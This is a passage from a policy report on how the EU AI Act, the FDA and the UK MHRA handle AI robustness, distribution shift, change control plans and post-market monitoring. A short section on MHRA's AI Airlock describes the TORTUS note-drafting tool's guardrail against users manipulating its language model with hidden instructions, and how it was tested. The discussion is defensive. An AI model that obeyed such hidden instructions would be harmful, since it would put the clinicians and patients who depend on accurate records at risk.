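A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change to the system that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial modifications. The hiring company could therefore retrain the software every quarter without a new assessment, if it described the retraining and its limits in advance.

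The definition covers changes to the system, but not changes in the world around it. If an employer begins to recruit mostly career changers, or a pandemic alters who applies, the software stays the same, so no new assessment is due, even if its accuracy falls sharply. The only duties that apply are the monitoring duty in Article 72 and the provider's duty to correct a product that no longer complies. Article 72 is therefore more important for shift than its general wording suggests.

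### The timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the sensitive uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under the Act's transitional rule, a system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

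The Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standards bodies accepted the request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and later expected to finish in early 2026. The main document on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft in December 2025. If suitable standards aren't delivered, the Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself.

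The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview of methods, which the European bodies have adopted. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a network's output stays within limits for a whole range of inputs. Part 3, on statistical methods, comes closest to the tests described in earlier sections. In the draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment in December 2025, the provider must:

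- describe the domain of use and the disturbances the system is likely to meet there;
- set thresholds, and justify them in writing;
- test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations;
- regularly collect data from actual use, and test the system against the same thresholds as before the sale.

The draft distinguishes robustness within the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a system meant to recognise German as spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is within the domain and Austrian German is outside it. The provider doesn't have to make the system work for Austrians, but testing it on them lets users know what to expect.

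A change in the mix of speakers also counts as a robustness concern. The draft gives the example of a system intended for equal numbers of men and women, but whose users are 80% men. If the system recognised 96% of men's words and 90% of women's, this shift would raise its average from 93% to 94.8%. It would still pass a check of the average against the old threshold, even though it serves women less well. The draft allows a provider to break results down by region of the domain. A regulator would do better to require this for every group that the instructions mention.

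Part 3 applies only to neural networks. It would not cover either version of the Epic sepsis model, because one is a logistic regression and the other is built from decision trees.

### What Spain's supervisory agency recommends

While providers wait for the standards, AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, offers a non-binding guide to robustness. It grew out of a Spanish pilot for a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop AI systems under an authority's supervision. The guide recommends six steps: set robustness goals and metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider goes back to whichever step can fix the problem.

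One of the guide's examples is software that helps police detect false crime reports. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each, and checks how much the output changes. This test is easy to run and can reveal a model that depends on a few keywords. But random word changes don't resemble the shifts likely in practice, such as a kind of fraud the model has never seen.

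The balanced sample is suitable for measuring stability, but not for estimating how many alerts are correct. If false reports are rare in practice, most of the people the software flags could be telling the truth, just as most positive tests for a rare disease can be wrong. AESIA considers wrongly flagging truthful people an especially serious error.

The guide assumes that the content of reports will change over time and has officers record the correct answer whenever the software makes a mistake. But officers will miss the software's most serious mistakes if they don't investigate at least a random sample of the reports it labels false.

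AESIA also says the provider should give customers a dashboard of robustness metrics and document the minimum acceptable values. If the system falls below them, it should alert a person, and it should be able to shut down safely if nobody responds in time. AESIA applies its advice on continuous learning to systems that the provider retrains from time to time, which goes beyond a literal reading of Article 15. It also asks for updated documentation and new evidence after a change in the operational context, although the Act does not require a new conformity assessment in that case.

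When correct answers aren't available, the guide suggests estimating performance from the model's confidence. As the retinal images showed, this can't detect concept shift, a kind of degradation that the guide tells providers to monitor.

### Is the Act too vague?

Article 15 doesn't specify a level of robustness, a test or a range of conditions. Nolte and colleagues add that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, or explain what role accuracy plays in measuring robustness. The Act also regulates whole systems, while most researchers test models, and a robust model doesn't guarantee a robust system. A hospital's warning system, for example, also depends on its alert threshold and on whether a nurse looks at the screen.

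Tamponi and colleagues trace the vagueness to the word "robustness" itself. A claim of robustness means little until the provider says which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. They compare two studies that used the same general type of neural network to detect disease in images. One, on kidney cancer, tested the network against deliberate manipulation of the images. The other trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Neither team could have learned much from the other's test about the risk it was worried about.

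This comparison and the evidence from earlier sections also support the usual defence of the Act, that a law covering toys, hiring and policing can't name a single test or accuracy level. One alert score for all hospitals would have given very different results at Michigan and Emory, and an accuracy limit for border photographs would not measure performance in fog. On this view, the law should state the goal, and the numbers should come from standards and the context of use.

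The defence works only if the standards do supply them. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of general standards that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. In its formal request, the Commission more practically asks for at least a range of technical options and guidance on how to apply them. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose general standards, specific standards for each field, and a public collection of tests that providers can add to. The collection could keep up with new methods better than a standard can, but it could also fill up with tests that providers find easy to pass. Its editors would therefore need evidence that each test predicts failures in use.

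Until then, each provider largely decides for itself what counts as robust. A careful provider may set a demanding threshold while a competitor sets a lenient one, and both can claim to comply. An authority can object that a threshold isn't appropriate to the intended purpose, but this will be hard to prove without a standard or a comparable product.

### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a Validity Case to make these choices explicit. In it, an institution states each claim it bases on an AI system's output, the people and setting the claim applies to, the evidence for it and the decisions it may support. The provider supplies evidence of what the system can do. The customer must show that this evidence applies to its own population and workflow. An assessor then reaches one of four findings, which the table applies to systems discussed earlier.

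| Finding | Consequence | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | A chatbot is "robust", with no stated tasks or languages |
| The evidence is insufficient | Gather more, narrow the use or don't rely on it | The retinal model's sensitivity for Native American patients, based on about 45 referable images |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with monitoring | A benefits assistant tested in English and Polish |
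| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and review past decisions | Version 1 of Epic's model as a warning before treatment begins, with an AUROC of 0.47 |

The proposal would fill the gap in the Act's rule on reassessment. The institution would have to list in advance the changes that require new evidence, such as a new patient population or workflow, and say who can suspend the system. The hiring software would then need a new check when the applicants change, even if the code has not changed. Assessors also could not average strong evidence on one question with weak evidence on another, so good driving on clear days could not offset dangerous driving in fog.

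The hiring example in the proposal shows that testing for shift isn't always enough. A model predicts how long employees will stay, and managers read a low score as a lack of diligence. The prediction could be accurate in every country and every year without measuring diligence, because people also leave over bad working conditions. A Validity Case would require the employer to drop that interpretation and to show separately that the forecast holds for all applicants, since the model learned only from people who were hired.

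The proposal's weakness is that it doesn't say how much evidence is enough. Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold and leave the decision to the assessor's judgement. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether assessors would reach consistent findings, or whether decisions would improve. A regulator could begin to find out by giving the same ten cases to several assessors and comparing their findings. The document could also become another form to fill in, particularly where providers assess themselves. The proposal calls for independent assessors when the consequences are severe, but the Act doesn't require them for hiring software.

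A public buyer could try the idea without a new law by making a Validity Case a condition of purchase now, well before the high-risk duties begin.

### A staged test with 59 repeats

A Validity Case still needs measurements, and *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to produce them. The researchers used smartphones to locate people in two German mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work. Ore and metal slightly distort the earth's magnetic field, and a neural network learned to recognise each stretch of tunnel and the walking direction from these distortions.

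Precision here means how often the network was right when it named a location, averaged over all locations. In the older mine, the researchers trained 112 versions of the network under each of three conditions. Median precision was 0.992 when they split the recordings at random, 0.797 when the phone had supplied no training data, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person were new. The random split was misleading because the network received overlapping 14-second stretches of data. At the shortest step between them, neighbouring stretches shared 99.86% of their measurements, so the test set was full of near-copies of the training data.

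The random split also didn't help in choosing a version. Once the researchers excluded a type of input that failed everywhere, a version's rank in the random split had almost no relation to its rank with a new phone or person.

Thirty-four months later, they returned with a newer phone and tested the old networks without retraining them. Only 42 of the original 95 combinations of place and direction were still accessible. The median precision of one group of networks, scored on all 95, fell from 0.656 to 0.187. About half of this drop came from most of the places no longer being in the test. A provider that monitors its product under Article 72 could misread such a drop if it compared two periods without checking that the task had stayed the same.

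Training the same design twice on the same data can produce different networks, because training starts from random numbers and processes the examples in random order. The researchers therefore trained some designs many times. In 34 of one design's 77 runs, the network collapsed and always named the same location. The design's average precision was still 0.325, about 31 times what guessing would achieve, so it would have passed a test based on the average.

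Platte and colleagues therefore judge a design by its 5% quantile, the precision that only the worst 5% of training runs fall below. They recommend at least 59 runs. Each run has a 95% chance of landing above the true 5% quantile, so the chance that at least one of n independent runs lands at or below it is

$$1-0.95^{n}$$

This is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.2% for 59, so they are right that 59 is the smallest number of runs for which the worst result is a lower bound on the 5% quantile with 95% confidence. The same reasoning gave 29 trials for a 10% failure rate in fog.

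The guarantee applies only to the lowest result. With 59 runs, the usual estimate of the 5% quantile lies between the third- and fourth-lowest results. Even the third-lowest gives only 57% confidence that the true quantile is no lower, so a regulator should ask for the lowest result as well as the estimate.

The 59 runs also measure only the variation caused by randomness in training. The study involved two people in each mine, and repeating the training cannot show how well the network would work for a third. To make the same claim about people, a provider would need to test the system on 59 randomly chosen people who had supplied no training data. It could then say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such people would get results at least as good as the worst of the 59. For a hospital product, the provider would need 59 hospitals chosen in the same way.

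Suppose a company sells software that rates warehouse workers' performance from the movements of a wristband, which would count as high-risk. It could adapt the method as follows:

1. Before testing, it sets a minimum accuracy of 85%, based on the harm that a wrong rating does to a worker.
2. It sets aside all recordings from one wristband model, from a group of workers and from the most recent six months.
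3. It trains the final design 59 times on the remaining data.
4. It tests every run on new wristbands, new workers and later recordings, first separately and then together.
5. It reports the worst run for each test in the instructions for use.
6. After the sale, it repeats the test on new recordings, with the same minimum.

If the worst runs reach 90% for new workers, 87% for new wristbands and 81% for later recordings, the software fails the test on later recordings. The company would have to improve it, or show that it stays above 85% for a shorter period and commit to an update before that period ends. A random split of the data might have given 95% and hidden the problem.

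The minimum precision has to depend on what the system is used for. Platte and colleagues considered limits of five and ten times the precision of guessing. Ten times would be a poor standard for a rescue, because with 42 possible answers it is a precision of only 24%, so a network could pass even if about three in four of the locations it named were wrong.

The minimal version of the protocol takes 22 hours on one graphics processor. For a model that takes a week to train, the 59 training runs would take more than a year on the same equipment, and for the largest language models they are infeasible. If the provider sells one fixed model, an authority can also test that model directly. Repeated training runs are more useful when the provider intends to retrain, because they show how bad an unlucky update could be.

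Platte and colleagues connect their protocol to Articles 9, 15 and 72 but don't claim that it would satisfy them legally. Their study also gives a good reason for Article 74. In two of their archived analysis files, some scores had been multiplied by 0.8 or 0.7 without explanation. The researchers found and reversed this by going back to the underlying results. An authority that saw only a provider's summary could not notice such a change.

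### What the Commission can demand of general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model, and inform companies that build on it about its abilities and limits. They have further duties if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than a certain amount of computation. They must evaluate such a model, including with adversarial tests, and they must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

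The Commission enforces these rules. It can request documents and demand access to a model to evaluate it. If necessary, it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these duties requires a general-purpose model to perform equally well across wordings, languages or long conversations. A company that builds hiring software on such a model has to ensure that the finished system meets Article 15 and test its performance across these conditions itself. It also needs to know when the underlying model changes, because an unplanned update that affects compliance could count as a substantial modification of its product.

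## Medical device regulators move from approval to continuous oversight

The EU AI Act can require a new assessment when a product changes, but not when the people it serves change. Medical device law in the United States and the United Kingdom has a similar weakness, because legislators wrote it for products that stay the same after sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can now approve some future changes in advance. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wants to oversee products for as long as hospitals use them.

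| Stage | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The FDA reviews the evidence, unless the software is exempt | Independent assessors called Approved Bodies check higher-risk products, and makers of the lowest-risk ones assess their own |
| Planned change | The FDA can approve it in advance | A draft law would allow this for products that an Approved Body checks |
| Routine use | Manufacturers report serious incidents | Manufacturers must collect and review safety and performance data, and the government plans stronger duties |
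| Decline in performance | The FDA can order a recall if serious harm is likely | MHRA can act against unsafe devices and will explore further powers |

### Approving a change before it happens

A predetermined change control plan describes changes that a manufacturer expects to make to its product. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress added such plans to device law in December 2022. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) notes that a plan also covers how to undo an update that makes the product worse.

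Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected cancers on mammograms. The FDA approved it for two types of scanner, on which it finds 88% of cancers. The company expects hospitals to buy a third type, so its plan has three parts:

1. The description of changes says that the company may add scanners above a stated resolution and retrain the software on their images. It doesn't allow the company to extend the software to another disease.
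2. The test protocol requires images of 400 women with cancer and 4,000 without, from at least five hospitals that supplied no training data. On the new scanner, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 83%. The protocol also sets limits for false alarms, for each age group and for the two old scanners.
3. The impact assessment lists what could go wrong, such as worse results on the old scanners after retraining, and explains which test would reveal it.

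If the software finds 352 of the 400 cancers on the new scanner, its sensitivity is 88% and the interval starts at 84.8%, so it passes this test. If it finds 340, its sensitivity is 85%, but the interval starts at 81.5% and it fails. The company must then improve the software and test it on fresh images, or give up the change.

The plan should also limit the number of attempts. Software with a true sensitivity of only 83% has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, but this rises to 12% over five attempts. Comparing each update only with the previous version is also risky. Five updates that each lose two points would lower sensitivity from 88% to 78%, even if each one looked acceptable. The FDA can prevent this by requiring that each update be compared with the version it originally approved.

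A change plan covers only what the manufacturer does. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast screening study in which a software update to the mammography equipment tripled the share of women the AI system recalled for further tests, even though the AI system itself had not changed. A change plan could allow the AI system's maker to correct the alert threshold quickly, but only after somebody noticed the problem.

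### What the FDA does not review

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, which rules out the mammography software. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. A tool that suggests a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and kidney function, and shows its calculation, could qualify.

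Hospital prediction models are harder to classify because a doctor can't easily review a score that combines dozens of inputs, especially if the alert calls for action within minutes. Even so, version 1 of Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption and relaxed its position on some software that gives a single recommendation.

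Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that such models should neither count as commercial devices nor go unregulated. He has a good point, because a hospital that builds a model for its own patients can't spread the cost of a regulatory application over hundreds of customers. But its patients need the same protection, so the rules would still have to require local validation and monitoring.

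For devices that it does review, the FDA asked for public comments in September 2025 on how to measure performance in real use. It asked which measures and data sources to use, what should trigger a response, and how people's use of a product affects its results. The request imposes no duties. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026, US and UK officials were still discussing how to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI. The change plan therefore remains the more developed part of the US approach.

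### Seven products in the AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is MHRA's regulatory sandbox for medical AI. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently replicate real-world performance.

The clearest evidence comes from TORTUS, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Its developer tested two safety mechanisms, first in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run under real conditions. The Shell, which removes statements the language model made up, worked in both tests. The Context Guardrail is meant to stop users from manipulating the model with hidden instructions. It greatly reduced out-of-scope output in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in the shadow run, because users there weren't trying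 to manipulate the model.

Even so, about 39% of real notes contained signs of output beyond the product's intended purpose when no guardrails were active, compared with 20% when they were. A note might, for example, suggest a diagnosis that the doctor had not made. If the Context Guardrail had no significant effect, most of this improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the Shell, unless the two results measure different things. Even with guardrails, one note in five may have gone beyond the intended purpose, which matters legally because that purpose determines how strictly MHRA regulates the product.

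TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use. If this means that 98.9% of statements in its notes were correct, and errors were independent, about 28% of notes with 30 statements would contain at least one error. Some of the MHRA's advisers wanted fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted they couldn't guarantee this for their own notes. They proposed judging errors by severity as well as frequency, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a misspelt street name.

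High accuracy can also make doctors less careful. Suppose the software makes 1.1 errors per 100 statements and doctors at first correct 80% of them, so 0.22 errors remain. After a year of mostly good notes, they correct only 30%, and 0.77 remain. Patients' records then contain 3.5 times as many errors, although the software is as accurate as before. A monitor that checks only the software would miss this change in context. Workshop participants suggested tracking how long doctors spend on each note and how much they edit. Both are imperfect signals, because correct notes also need less time and editing.

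A second product, Octopath, examines tissue slides for cancer. Its sensitivity was about 91% but varied noticeably from week to week, which its developer attributed to changes in the patients. Chance could explain some of this variation. With 40 cancers a week and no real change, weekly sensitivity would usually fall between 82% and 100%. A regulator should therefore ask for the number of cases before accepting an explanation.

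Octopath also found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. This complicates the choice of reference data. Suppose pathologists mark 100 dividing cells, the software marks the same 100 plus 32 others, and staining confirms the original 100 and 25 of the others. Then 76% of the software's detections are correct when judged against the pathologists, and 95% when judged against the stain. A hospital that switched its reference from pathologists to staining would measure a large improvement even though the software hadn't changed.

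The Airlock is better at revealing problems than at measuring how common they are. Four of the seven products, including Octopath, went through only simulation workshops. According to MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026), the companies and organisations behind the products carried out all the tests and analyses, and MHRA advised on the design. The general conclusion about controlled testing agrees with the Oxford chatbot trial, but no independent team has yet repeated the TORTUS results.

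### A change plan tied to monitoring

The Airlock's most detailed change plan was for NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, which drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. The plan covers changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring. Each kind of change has its own triggers, required evidence and human approval.

The plan uses the same measures for updates as for routine monitoring, including how often the tool invents facts and how complete its summaries are. An update that fails a check can't go ahead. Using the same measures makes it harder for a provider to test an update on an easy measure while patients experience a problem that shows up only in routine monitoring. The case study confirmed that a second language model can't be the only judge of the summaries, so clinicians still have to check some of them.

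DeepX Health, which makes software for sorting suspicious skin lesions, explored whether a change plan could gradually reduce the number of results that a clinician confirms. The model would stay the same, but each of its errors would be more likely to reach a patient. MHRA therefore concludes that the type of change isn't enough to decide whether it needs a new assessment.

DeepX also asked whether a manufacturer could use a change plan to fix poor performance on underrepresented skin tones. The UK may have too few images of these patients, and images from other countries may come from different cameras or show disease of different severity. The manufacturer must also make sure the fix doesn't worsen results for other patients. A plan could allow the manufacturer to train on foreign images but require a test on UK patients, with a minimum for every skin tone.

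The UK had no legal provisions for such plans during the Airlock's second phase. A 2026 draft law would introduce them, but only for products that an Approved Body checks, which excludes most of the lowest-risk devices and many laboratory tests. PANProfiler Colorectal, which examines slides for bowel cancer, would be among the excluded products. Its developer improved the software without changing its purpose, but found no clear guidance on whether the update counted as significant.

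### What the National Commission recommends

The MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. In the commission's call for evidence, 73% of 761 respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents were not a random sample, but they included clinicians, patients and companies.

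The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) highlights four:

- Staged authorisation would let hospitals use new models under close supervision before the models receive fuller authorisation, much as learner drivers in the UK display L-plates.
- Continuous monitoring would follow a device throughout its working life.
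- A public search tool would show safety information about each device, including incidents.
- MHRA would receive stronger enforcement powers.

On 6 October the government confirmed that it would take forward all 44, as Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports. This did not change the law. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), MHRA has promised draft guidance on change plans by December 2026, then, by spring 2027, a detailed timetable and a consultation on which software counts as a medical device. MHRA has so far committed only to exploring staged authorisation.

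AI products can fail after approval even if they don't change. The breast screening software recalled three times as many women even though it hadn't learned anything new. Lawrence Tallon, MHRA's chief executive, justifies the reforms by saying that AI products keep changing after approval: "they learn, they adapt, they drift" (Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*). This is true of products that learn in use or receive frequent updates, but if the UK required monitoring only for those products, it would miss many of the failures monitoring is meant to catch.

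### Matching the response to the drift

Responses to an alarm can range from a note in a file to an immediate shutdown. Rotalinti and colleagues present the consensus of an MHRA-hosted working group on how to choose a response. They assess the speed, size, cause and impact of "drift", their term for distribution shift. Gradual drift may take five to ten years, while abrupt drift appears within days or weeks. They suggest measuring size by, for example, the loss of AUROC or the number of patients whose treatment would change.

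The table applies these ideas to five examples.

| Example | Speed and size | Probable response |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner update triples recalls | Days, large | Pause the software or correct its threshold for the new scanner version |
| Patients slowly become older | Years, small | Keep measuring and recalibrate during routine maintenance |
| A new guideline changes who has the disease | Immediate, often large | Warn users or pause the software until its maker has updated it |
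| An epidemic makes the disease more common | Weeks, large | Adjust the predicted risks and check whether staff can handle the alerts |
| Sensitivity falls for one small group | Variable, small on average | Restrict use for that group while someone finds the cause |

For the last row, the size of the change alone is a poor guide to its impact, because average performance barely changes when a system performs badly for a small group. Rotalinti and colleagues therefore include fairness and data protection in the assessment of impact. Drift that leads to unfair treatment of a group may breach UK data protection law even if it poses little clinical danger, so the MHRA may not be the only regulator involved.

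The framework has two thresholds, one that triggers a warning and one that requires action. Suppose the mammography company sets the warning threshold at a sensitivity of 86% and the action threshold at 83%. If sensitivity falls by half a point a year, the company has six years between the two. If it falls by two points a month, the company has six weeks. A company that reviews its data every quarter could handle the slow decline but would learn of the fast one too late.

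To find the cause, Rotalinti and colleagues advise checking performance first, then the patients and equipment, and finally how doctors assign diagnoses. This order can be too slow for sudden drift, because measuring performance requires diagnoses that may arrive months later. A hospital that sees recalls triple overnight should check for equipment changes immediately. Rotalinti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably tell how much each cause contributes when several occur together. Their framework is expert opinion, and nobody has tested whether hospitals that use it respond faster or avoid more harm.

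### Who monitors, and who pays

Rotalinti and colleagues write that new guidance makes the manufacturer primarily responsible for monitoring, while regulators check that it takes place. Monitoring requires both the manufacturer and the hospital. The manufacturer knows the product and can compare many hospitals, but the hospital has the diagnoses, knows when it replaced a scanner, and sees whether doctors still read the results carefully.

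The Commission's recommendation 28 asks manufacturers and healthcare providers to divide their duties clearly in contracts, as Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports. A contract can take local conditions into account. However, a small hospital has little bargaining power against a large vendor and could end up with duties it can't fulfil. The government's planned working group on responsibilities could provide a standard division that applies unless both sides agree otherwise:

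- The manufacturer supplies the monitoring software, analyses the results from all hospitals and pays for both.
- The hospital reports changes in equipment, patients and guidelines, and has clinicians check an agreed sample of cases.
- Either side can pause the product, and must tell the other immediately.
- The regulator audits the monitoring and receives every result beyond the action threshold.

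Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) predicts that developers will need to invest in monitoring systems and data analysis, while Mondaq predicts a greater burden on healthcare providers and others that adopt AI. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, says the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

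Small hospitals see too few cases to quickly detect a decline in an AI device's performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, with a 5% false alarm rate, a hospital needs about 70 confirmed cases. At five cases a month, this takes 14 months. Ten such hospitals that pool their data need about six weeks. But pooling can hide a failure at one hospital. If sensitivity drops to 60% at a single hospital, the average for all ten falls only from 90% to 87%. Small hospitals should therefore pool their data to detect general decline and also watch for local warning signs that can be tracked without confirmed diagnoses, such as a sudden rise in alerts.

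The Airlock is too small to take over this work. BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process* puts its funding at £1.2 million a year until 2029. At seven products a year, that would be about £170,000 each. This is a reasonable price for learning how to write good rules, but the MHRA couldn't supervise every product this way.

### What a regulator can do about a decline

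Monitoring protects patients only if a bad result leads to action. According to the MHRA, current surveillance rules assume that changes are easy to detect, and incidents usually trigger action. A gradual loss of sensitivity may never produce a clear incident, because a doctor who misses a cancer rarely knows that the software, as it performed a year earlier, would have found it. Even clear incidents can go unreported. Many clinicians don't know that Yellow Card, the UK's scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices, also covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*.

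The Commission wants MHRA to be able to remove products that stop working effectively and to penalise their developers. The government has agreed only that MHRA should explore additional powers. The regulator will also need a minimum performance level to enforce. If the mammography software's sensitivity falls from 88% to 82%, its maker could argue that it is still useful. A minimum of 83% in the original authorisation would make clear that the software no longer met the required standard.

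Withdrawing a product immediately can sometimes be less safe than restricting it. If a hospital relies on software to read scans, removing it overnight could delay diagnoses for every patient. Regulators therefore also need milder powers, such as requiring a second reader, stopping new sales or limiting use to scanners on which the product still works. They should still withdraw a product at once if it worsens quickly or endangers patients in a way that staff can't control.

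### Does early release put patients at risk?

Supporters of continuous oversight argue that testing a device before sale is not enough. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who led the Commission's technology group, points out that generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, says the company's monitoring of AI in NHS hospitals shows that performance can change in routine use. The company sells this monitoring, but the mammography and TORTUS findings support his claim. Industry also hopes for faster approval. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that two-thirds of industry respondents to the Commission's call for evidence said the current rules restrict innovation, and techUK welcomes staged authorisation.

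The main objection to staged authorisation is that the first patients would be treated with a product whose safety is less certain. Staging can still reduce total harm. If a product makes a serious error in 1% of cases, a first stage with 1,000 patients would expose about ten people to a serious error, while immediate release to 100,000 would expose about 1,000. This advantage disappears if companies use the first stage to replace tests they could have done before involving any patients. The regulator should therefore require external validation and a silent run first, and use the supervised stage only for questions that these can't answer.

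Those first patients may also have rights as research participants. The UK's Health Research Authority told the Commission that the rules need to be clearer about when AI activities count as research (HRA, 2026). If a supervised release counts as research, it may need ethical review and patients' consent. Calling it a stage of authorisation should not be a way to avoid these protections.

The first stage could also make a product look safer than it will be once close supervision ends, because supervisors will correct many errors before they affect anyone. The regulator should therefore count every error that supervisors correct, as well as those that reach patients. It could then reduce supervision in steps and restore it if more errors begin to reach patients.
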